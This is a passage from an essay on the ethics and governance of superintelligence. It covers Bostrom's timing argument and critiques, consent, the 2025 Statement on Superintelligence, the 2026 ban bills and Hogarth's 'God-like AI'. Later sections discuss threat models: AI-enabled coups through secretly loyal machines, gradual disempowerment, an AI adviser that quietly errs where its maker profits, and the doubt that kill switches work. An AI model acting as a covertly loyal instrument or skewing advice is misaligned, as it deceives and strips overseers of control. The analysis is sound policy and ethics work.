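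The two papers are consistent, because only the 2003 argument includes possible people. "Astronomical Waste" already included the point that anyone who cares only about existing people has reason to want the technology within their lifetimes. But the results differ greatly. If other dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until the risk from launching is about 1%. Starting from 50%, and with the risk again falling by a tenth each year, that takes about 37 years rather than 9.4. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

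The forum post objects that the 2003 argument concerned events that would end all intelligent life on Earth, such as a huge asteroid impact. A superintelligence that killed us would itself be intelligent, and it might fill the galaxies. The future would then still have value only if the superintelligence's existence were worth something, which is as doubtful as it is for Hugo de Garis's artilects.

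One critic of the 2026 paper asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose a king in 1300 had found a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone. The average result is 70 years, more than most of his subjects could expect, so by the paper's reasoning he should have given it to them. Nobody alive today would have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, that doesn't count against his decision, but most people will think the reasoning is badly wrong.

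The omission also matters on a much shorter timescale. About 130 million babies are born each year, so after a 9.4-year wait, more than a billion people left out of the calculation would be alive and exposed to the launch. Most would be healthy children, who have the most to gain from further delay.

Bostrom replied in the discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has a share of the votes. That seems right, since the interests of people who are about to die should count for a great deal. But giving even a small share of the votes to future generations changes the outcome. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the main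 example, this would allow a wait of nearly 20 years and reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

### What people want besides years

A count of life-years also leaves out some wishes of people alive today. Many want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue, and even someone with a person-affecting view can count these wishes because existing people hold them. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but he thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. He said in the discussion that the wish for the world not to end belonged to the impersonal analysis he had put off.

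Häggström thinks Bostrom's calculation misses most of what people care about. He says that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth accepting for a life of a thousand years, they would probably dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender could say that people are confused about what is good for them, but Häggström calls it paternalism to give them long life on those terms.

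He has no survey to support this guess, and some evidence points against it. One participant in the discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to people's reluctance to pay for action on climate change. The psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that most people, when asked in a simple way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people. Many more considered it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to imagine a very good long-term future. But people who think extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves could still refuse to risk those deaths.

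### Killing 97% of people

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A critic in the discussion pointed out that, in the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts exactly the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Almost everyone would call it monstrous to kill 7.76 billion people so that the other 240 million could live 1,400 years each. Yet this plan passes Bostrom's first test, because the survivors would live 336 billion years in total, compared with the 320 billion that all eight billion people would otherwise have.

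The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should consider the original gamble worse than this plan, because the 240 million could have descendants. The same comparison applies to the later models. The main example would allow a plan certain to kill 18.6% of people, or about 1.5 billion.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not whether it is acceptable, and that the later models include other factors. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to continue, even if the numbers are the same, and that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives.

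His second point has some force for a government that merely fails to stop a company, but less for the company, which is building the dangerous system itself. And if two cases can have equal totals and still differ morally in this way, a favourable total cannot show that the launch is permissible. Inequality does distinguish the cases, since nobody in the original gamble is sacrificed for someone luckier. But it is odd to defend a risk on the grounds that it would kill everyone equally if it went wrong.

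### Nicholas Decker's bolder defence

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker defends the conclusion without Bostrom's caution. He argues that everyone will die anyway, so extinction only makes those deaths come sooner. He would rather develop AGI at a substantial risk of extinction than give it up. He also thinks that death does not matter at all to the dead, because they experience nothing.

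These claims don't fit together well. If being dead is no loss to anyone, people gain little when superintelligence saves them from it. Decker can answer that the extra years are good because people enjoy them, but extinction also takes away years that people would have enjoyed. A girl who dies at ten instead of eighty loses seventy of those years, and "moving her death forward" is just another way to describe that loss. To be consistent, he has to count both the years gained and the years lost, as Bostrom does, and accept that waiting may be better.

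Decker also argues that people who believe in rights are hypocrites if they object, because they risk other people's lives whenever they drive. He says that once they debate how much risk is too much, they have accepted that only consequences matter. But someone can support a specific speed limit because pedestrians have a right not to face more than a small danger, however much drivers would gain. Drivers and pedestrians also benefit from much the same roads, and most people both drive and walk.

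Decker's last claim is that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Some people surely would, though Häggström's imagined respondent would refuse. The answer must depend on the size of the risk, which Decker does not specify.

### Whether the paper recommends anything

Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, and the paper shocked him. He regards the statement about the person-affecting view as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste and, when critics call this reckless, reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the other half of the analysis may come too late to be useful.

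Philosophers may reasonably work out the consequences of views they don't hold, but the paper's language is not always conditional. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only for people who disregard future generations. In one version he writes that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version he writes only that this is "plausible". He conceded in the discussion that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications, and said the same was true of much of his work. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the abstract, which does mention the person-affecting view.

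The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A surgeon who is sure that the odds favour the patient still has to ask his permission. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and said that an analysis like his could inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. But Häggström complains that Bostrom does not address consent in the paper. Unlike ordinary surgery, this operation would also be performed on eight billion people at once, including those who had refused it.

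## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and the demand for consent

Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people, the patients in Nick Bostrom's surgery analogy, whether they want superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording.

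The first condition concerns the size of the risk, and the second concerns who may accept it. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe, people could reasonably refuse it. The preamble, which Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes, mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction. If most voters wanted to take the risk before scientists agreed, the prohibition would still stand, which would protect children and others who had no vote.

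### Who signed and who did not

The statement's signatories agree on little else. They include the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry also signed. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed about 134,000 signatures, or one for every 60,000 people alive.

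Signatories do not all read the statement in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. On Russell's reading, it resembles the rule for new medicines, which companies must show to be safe before selling them. But while drug regulators specify the trials a company has to pass, nobody has specified how to measure scientific consensus or public support for superintelligence, or in which countries, so there is no agreed test for lifting the prohibition.

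The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not sign. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, said at the launch that he sympathised with them, because each feels unable to stop while the others carry on. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, rejected the Statement. He argued that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one, so a prohibition would have to exempt some approved institution, giving it a monopoly on an immensely powerful technology. This is a real difficulty for the first condition, because although researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, somebody would eventually have to build a superintelligence, and the signatories have not agreed on who should.

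According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House also accuse the institute of "doomerism" that will slow innovation and let China get ahead. If they are right about China, a prohibition in one country might not spare anyone the risk, but that would not mean the people at risk had agreed to it.

### The bills of 2026

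In March 2026, a coalition of unions, faith groups and campaigners repeated the two conditions in a longer list of demands, as The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports. In September, politicians in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence outright.

Alex Sobel MP introduced the British bill on 8 September. Miotti, whose organisation, ControlAI, drafted it, calls it the first in the world in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the authorities. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support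 the bill, but his government said it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of getting much beyond its second reading, due on 13 November.

Burnham has since moved part of the way toward this position. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a "tipping point", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He wants countries to agree on four guardrails, one of which would require developers to be open with governments and the public about the risks. This openness would help people make an informed choice, but he has not proposed a prohibition that they could decide whether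 to lift.

The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill because superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Both versions have gone to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.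 The objection has some force, because the definition includes any system that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, and whether current AI qualifies depends largely on whether it is compared with an average person or the best expert.

A permanent ban also goes further than the argument from consent can justify. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, lack of consent would no longer be a reason to forbid it. A later Congress could repeal the law, but Sanders and Casar still need another argument for making it permanent, such as the claim that no superintelligence could ever be safe.

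### What the taxi driver owes his passengers

Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. The driver wants to jump a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, but he asks you first, and if you say no, he waits for the ship to pass. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, who has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

Häggström mentions two other differences. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The stakes are also far larger with AI, both in the lives at risk and in the good it might do. He thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. This seems right about consent, but larger stakes could be a reason for restraint or against it. If each passenger has 40 years left, a 1% risk of death shortens their life by 146 days on average, and the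 jump saves only five minutes. The jump is absurd on those terms, but superintelligence might offer far more benefit relative to its risk.

Suppose, then, that everyone in the taxi has swallowed a slow poison, and the hospital is across the bridge. The jump may now be a good bet for all of them, but the driver should still ask, because they are able to answer and the lives are theirs. The consent objection to superintelligence makes the same demand:

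1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Exposing people to such a risk wrongs them unless they agree to it or something else justifies it.
3. Almost nobody has agreed to it.
4. Nothing else justifies it.
5. So whoever builds it wrongs everyone else, even if they survive and benefit.

A company can dispute the first premise by showing that the risk is small, as the Statement's first condition invites it to do. The third premise is hard to dispute. Using a chatbot, as hundreds of millions of people do, does not mean agreeing to the risk that its maker's next product will kill you, and someone who gives up ChatGPT is in as much danger as before. The other two premises are harder to assess, because they depend on what would count as agreement and what could justify a risk without it.

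### Whether anyone can consent to the unpredictable

Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who understands the risk and can refuse. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody could give informed consent to building superintelligence, because people cannot fully understand how a much cleverer system reaches its decisions or predict what it will do. Nobody could therefore tell the public what they were agreeing to, so even unanimous agreement would not be informed. He concludes that building superintelligence is an unethical experiment on human subjects.

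This is too strong, because people can knowingly accept uncertainty. In 1967, Louis Washkansky agreed to the first human heart transplant, although nobody could tell him how long he would live. He lived for 18 days. His consent could still be informed if he understood that the doctors did not know. But he was already dying of heart failure and risked only his own life, and the next patient could learn from what happened to him. People agreeing to superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives, and if it went wrong, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

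If Yampolskiy were right, the public could never meet the Statement's second condition in an informed way, and the prohibition would in effect be permanent. The signatories can answer that the first condition makes the second possible, because once researchers broadly agreed on what a superintelligence would do and how people could control it, they could explain that to everyone else. Passengers can consent to a flight without understanding jet engines, as long as somebody does. Researchers have not yet reached such agreement, so there is good reason to distrust any claim that the public has already made an informed choice.

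### A veto for everyone, or a vote

Even with good information, somebody would refuse. If only one person in a million did, that would be 8,000 people. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose 2006 article Häggström discusses, thinks this makes the medical idea of informed consent unsuitable for large projects. If each person has a veto, almost every project that affects many people becomes impossible, and nobody could have built railways or power grids. If a majority can overrule the rest, the result may be legitimate, but Hansson would not call it informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". In the taxi, one passenger's refusal should be enough, and he could also get out, but people who refuse superintelligence cannot leave the world it would affect.

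The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong addressed the same problem in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016). Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but it could also change rainfall for farmers who had never heard of the plan. Wong distinguished explicit consent, which people express, from implied consent, which others infer from their conduct, and hypothetical consent, which people would give under suitable conditions, for example if they were reasonable and well informed.

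The weaker kinds of consent, implied and hypothetical, don't help the AI companies much. Conduct implies consent only if people know what it signifies and could have acted differently to avoid the risk. Hypothetical consent is more promising, because it depends on whether a fair-minded person could accept the gamble. But a dying man and the parent of a healthy child could reasonably disagree about whether to accept it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also pointed out, in criticising John Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. For example, you may not take someone's car just because they would have agreed to sell it to you.

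Häggström accepts that individual consent is too much to ask and proposes collective consent instead. He wants democratic elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed about them. In August 2025 he saw no such elections. American politicians began competing over AI policy before the 2026 midterm elections, which is a start. But Americans are about 4% of humanity, so if they voted for a superintelligence, they would be accepting the risk on behalf of everyone else.

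### Hansson's alternative

Hansson has also proposed a way to justify risks without everyone's consent. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he holds that each person has a right not to face risks that others impose, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to *her* advantage. Driving can qualify, since pedestrians also benefit from the roads, and people accept some danger from one another in return for similar freedoms.

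This differs from adding up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose that everyone alive has 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence would offer a treatment adding 10 years to the life of anyone who gets it. Half of humanity would certainly get it, while each of the other half would have a one in ten chance. The highest extinction risk at which each group would still gain in life expectancy is:

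- for those certain of treatment, 1 − 40/50 = 20%
- for those with a one in ten chance, 1 − 40/41, or about 2.4%
- for humanity on average, 1 − 40/45.5, or about 12%.

Someone who maximises total years of life could accept a risk of up to 12%. Under Hansson's rule, with advantage also measured in years of life, the limit is 2.4%, because any higher risk would leave half of humanity worse off. The companies could raise the limit by guaranteeing treatment to everyone, so the rule does not amount to a ban. It gives them a reason to commit to sharing the benefits, by binding agreement, before they take the risk.

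Superintelligence would still be hard to justify under the requirement of fairness. Drivers and pedestrians impose small risks on one another over many years, so someone who is hurt in an accident has usually already benefited from the roads. Villagers in Malawi impose no comparable risk on OpenAI, and if the gamble fails, no one could compensate them later.

Hansson's rule also depends on what counts as a single practice. Almost any reckless project would pass if people could group it with enough good ones. For example, a defender might count superintelligence as part of modern technology, which has benefited nearly everyone through vaccines and fertilisers. A more sensible test is whether each person is better off taking this particular risk than seeking the same benefits in safer ways. The Statement's supporters say that controllable AI tools could provide most of what people want, such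 as cures for diseases. If so, superintelligence fails the test even for many of the people who would be treated first. If only superintelligence could cure ageing, the answer is less clear.

### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute published a survey along with the Statement. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the developers had never asked humanity if this was OK: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable". The survey covered 2,000 adults, all of them American. In February 2026 the institute surveyed likely voters, asking them to choose between pairs of opposing statements, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration's own website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the result on superintelligence. In Britain, the polling company YouGov asked a similar question for ControlAI in January 2025.

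| Survey | People asked | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never develop it | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibit superintelligence | 69% |

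The three results are similar, but the rise from 60% to 69% does not show a trend because the questions and the people differed. Campaigners for a ban paid for all three surveys, and their choice of wording influences the results. Only 5% supported the status quo in the autumn survey. However, the summary quoted under *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development", which few people would choose. Tegmark then claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who did not pick the status quo, even people who were unsure or only wanted more regulation. The 64% is better evidence of opposition, though it combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would welcome it once it was safe.

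Surveys with questions not written by campaigners also show support for caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and 9% preferred faster development. The question included a drawback, but it was about rules rather than a prohibition. None of these surveys shows how people would choose between a stated risk of extinction and a stated chance of curing their own cancer.

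A poll is better evidence that consent is missing than that it exists. If about two-thirds of respondents would rather wait, a company cannot plausibly claim strong public support. But even if two-thirds wanted superintelligence tomorrow, their answers would not commit anybody, because people answer polls in a few minutes, with little information and without expecting the result to bind them. The other third would not have agreed at all, and most of the people exposed to the risk live outside Britain and the United States. A large citizens' assembly that heard from both sides and drew its members from many countries would be better evidence, though its members would have no authority to accept the risk for others unless governments granted it.

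### Deaths from not building

A possible reply to the demand for consent starts from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. If a superintelligence could prevent those deaths, forbidding it would also leave people to die without their consent, and a critic who insists on consent seems obliged to respect theirs too.

Many philosophers answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot gave a pair of examples in which saving five people means that one other person dies. In the first, a driver hurrying to the five is permitted to leave behind someone he could have saved instead. In the second, that person is trapped on the only road to the five, and the driver is not permitted to run him over. On this view, a company whose AI kills everyone has done something worse than a company that holds off on building such AI while people die of old age.

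James Rachels denied that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. In one of his cases, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. In another, a man comes to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. The second man seems just as bad as the first. This is good reason to think that allowing a death can be as bad as causing one when a rescue would require no sacrifice. It doesn't show that anyone may rescue people by endangering others.

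The reply has more force against a government that bans superintelligence than against a company that decides not to build it, because a ban also stops other people from attempting a rescue. Someone who holds back a lifeguard harms the drowning swimmer, even though he never touches her. But he may be right to do it if the lifeguard is about to drive a motorboat through a crowd of bathers. Whether a ban is more like protecting the bathers or abandoning the swimmer depends on how dangerous the superintelligence would be and whether people could make it safer by waiting.

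The distinction between causing and allowing death also does not make deaths from delay unimportant. If all deaths count equally, a year's delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.08 points. But if the total risk of extinction were one in a million, even that person should want to go ahead, because the 8,000 expected deaths would count as 80,000, against 62 million from a year's delay.

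A rule of consent needs a default for when people disagree, though it may still seem unfair that building superintelligence needs people's consent while delay does not. If everyone could veto both, one person could forbid building and another could forbid waiting, and no policy would respect them both. The usual default is that a person may refuse a danger others want to impose on her, but may not demand that others accept a danger for her sake. In 1978, Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the operation, and McFall died.

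People who hope that superintelligence will save them are in a position like McFall's, except that they need eight billion people to take the risk. The default has exceptions. Governments conscript soldiers and sometimes make vaccination compulsory, but they normally do so through laws that the people affected can oppose and later change. The Statement's second condition would give the dying such a say, along with everyone else, but not a right to have everyone take the risk for their sake.

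## Ian Hogarth's "God-like AI", and the costs that remain if it works

The British technology investor Ian Hogarth wanted the companies building superintelligence to slow down, though he understood people who hope it will cure cancer. He explained this sympathy in the Financial Times in April 2023 by writing about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015. She tried to go on working for as long as she could, while her family hoped that a new treatment would arrive in time.

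Hogarth called their goal "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. The website Longreads quotes his warning that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Most of the debate has been about destruction, but people could become obsolete even if nobody died.

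At a dinner in London, Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was, and the researcher said it was possible "from now onwards". Back home, Hogarth thought of his four-year-old and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He included himself in the complaint, since he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. From talking to industry leaders, he thought they had three main motives. They believed that success would be hugely good for humanity and that it would go better in their own hands, and they wanted to be remembered, but he didn't mention a wish to live longer.

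Hogarth proposed "the Island", a highly secure, isolated facility that would be the only legal place to try to build God-like AI. Nobody could sell the result until it was provably safe. He also supported turning the AI companies into something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together.

### An inspector without a veto

Two months after the essay, the British government put Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce, as ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* reported. The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models for dangerous abilities. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he gave up his Anthropic shares at their price on the day he became chair. Anthropic is now worth many times as much, so avoiding this conflict of interest probably cost him a lot of money.

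The institute has about 100 employees and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it will get another £120 million.

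This is much less than Hogarth asked for. Nobody has built the Island, the companies are still competing, and the institute that tests their models cannot make them stop if it finds a danger. Even the testing depends on other people's goodwill. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House had barred Britain from the latest American models until the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access. Narayan calls control over such technology a question of "democratic power". But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, points out that his plans contain "no obligation on AI developers".

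The Island would also not stop whoever controlled a safe machine from transforming the world without asking anyone else. Hogarth's plan would allow somebody to sell a machine once scientists there had proved it safe, in the sense that it would kill nobody and would do what its owner asked.

### What "godlike" adds to "very capable"

After losing to DeepMind's program in 2017, the Go champion Ke Jie said that it had become "like a god of Go". But the program had no influence beyond the board. A godlike machine in Hogarth's sense would also have some of the following properties, which can occur separately:

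- *Power nobody can check.* A dictator with nuclear weapons comes close to having this, though he is no cleverer than his subjects.
- *Reasoning nobody can follow.* The 166-page machine proof that troubled Scott Aaronson may be an example, but it gives nobody power over anyone.
- *Authority that people defer to or revere.* The oracle at Delphi had this for centuries without an army or any special intelligence.

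Some readers who agreed with Hogarth thought the phrase "God-like AI" was sensational and gave critics an easy target. In *AI*, a column in the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) objects even to the name "artificial intelligence" because he thinks such a machine performs tasks without thinking. Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that seeing practical technological goals in religious terms is dangerous.

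The complaint is fair, because God is traditionally good as well as all-powerful, so "godlike" can make a machine sound more trustworthy than it is, or harder to stop. Any real machine would need electricity and chips, and for some time it would need people to build things for it. But its owner could escape control with less than omnipotence, as long as he had more power than courts, voters and rivals could muster against him.

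### Power nobody can check

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks the race for superintelligence is largely a race for power. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists the benefits the builders hope for, such as cures for disease, an end to ageing and fusion energy, and adds power, which they seldom mention. Aguirre argues that none of the builders would keep that power, because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. But if an owner could control one, that success would be a problem for everyone else.

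According to Aguirre, companies want AGI because it can replace workers one for one, and wages make up a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. People would lose leverage over their rulers as well as income. Rulers have always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could strike, withhold their money or refuse to shoot. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served people partly because they could not run without them. Once machines do the work, that pressure weakens, even if nobody plans to seize power.

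Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for human cooperation, which has limited what coup plotters can do. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after Soviet commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines would refuse such an order only if someone had built them to, and a company head could secretly make them loyal to himself.

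Oil states offer a rough comparison, because a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth has tended to keep autocrats in power. But Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. This suggests that people could share the wealth from AI and keep control of their governments, provided their institutions were strong before the wealth arrived.

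Even if an unchecked owner cured cancer and gave everyone a comfortable income, people would still depend on his goodwill, and then on his successor's. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Many poor people would accept that dependence in exchange for the cures and the income, and they could fairly say that people dying of malaria aren't free either. But their need is a reason to give them the cures, which doesn't require anyone to hold unchecked power.

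Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to believe AI would naturally favour democracy and peace the way he thinks it will favour health. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and use it to spread the benefits. That might keep dictators from winning, but voters in those democracies would still need a way to restrain their own governments and companies.

### Reasoning nobody can follow

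People could also lose the ability to govern themselves even if everyone involved meant well. Suppose a minister has to answer many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dam will hold. She is right 90% of the time, her AI adviser is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

- The AI is right and she is wrong in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of cases.
- She is right and the AI is wrong in 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% of cases.

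When they disagree, she is right only one time in twelve. If she cannot follow the AI's reasoning, she cannot tell which time that is, so a conscientious minister should always defer to it. Voters who want good decisions would replace a minister who didn't. After a few years her signature would be a formality, although nobody had taken any power from her and the dams would be safer.

Aguirre thinks it disingenuous to call this "advice". The minister can't understand the basis of the decision, and the machine might have given her an equally convincing case for the opposite one. Suppose the 1% of cases it gets wrong were those in which its maker had money at stake. Each would look to the minister like any other disagreement, and she would give way.

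Even so, a patient who takes a doctor's advice without understanding it usually decides for himself what he wants from the treatment. A machine may be able to work out which dam would flood the fewest houses, but whether to flood a valley for cheap electricity depends partly on what people care about. People could decide such questions themselves and leave the engineering to machines. This would preserve a good deal of self-government, though most political decisions involve both values and engineering, and a persuasive machine could change what people care about.

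Who makes the decisions can matter even if machines would make better ones. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, said that he would prefer a country run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans, because Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. People who handed their decisions to machines they could neither understand nor dismiss would lose the ability to make such a change, however good the decisions were at first.

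Engineers may be able to reduce this problem. According to a report described in Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, researchers must deliberately design future models so that people can monitor them. The report also calls the AI "kill switch" a metaphor, since nobody has proved that one would work. But if models had to be slower or less capable for people to follow them, competition would tempt companies to build models that people couldn't follow.

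### Reverence, and the charge of idolatry

The Catholic Church objects to the reverence itself. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, argues roughly as follows:

1. People long for meaning, and only communion with God can truly satisfy them.
2. As society drifts away from God and futurists promise superhuman machines, some people look to AI for meaning.
3. Putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, which the Bible forbids.
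4. AI is more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths but could not speak.
5. AI comes from human minds, human writing and human labour. People who worship it are therefore really worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work".

Pope Leo XIV has since compared the AI race to the Tower of Babel. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) describes the tower in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, as a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. He is objecting to overreaching ambition more than to worship. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, note that he presented the encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the Church is evidently willing to talk to the people building AI.

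The first and third steps of the idolatry argument depend on religious belief. The Vatican also quotes the Book of Wisdom, which holds that a man is better than the idols he makes because he is alive and they are not. Someone who thinks a machine might become conscious will not accept this reason. Unlike the golden calf in Exodus, which could do nothing for its worshippers, a superintelligence might cure people's diseases.

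A superintelligence would be more like a Roman emperor, whose subjects had practical reasons to burn incense to him. The main danger of treating the emperor as a god was that nobody could tell him he was wrong. A secular reader can accept this part of the objection. People should trust a machine only as far as the evidence supports, however fluently it speaks, and should never treat questioning it as disloyalty. Daniel Faggella's hope that people would gladly let a worthy successor decide the future of life is hard to reconcile with this.

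The Vatican's point about responsibility doesn't require faith either. The Vatican quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to shift responsibility onto machines. When a bank manager tells a customer that the computer decided to refuse a loan, the manager is treating a product as an authority, and the customer has nobody to argue with.

The charge applies to people who would obey or worship a superintelligence, and to builders who encourage them to. It doesn't show that building one is wrong in itself, since an engineer might build one and use it without reverence, as a doctor uses a scanner.

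### Skill and purpose

People who defer to a machine may also forget how to manage without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish clinics began using it to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else at the clinics may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

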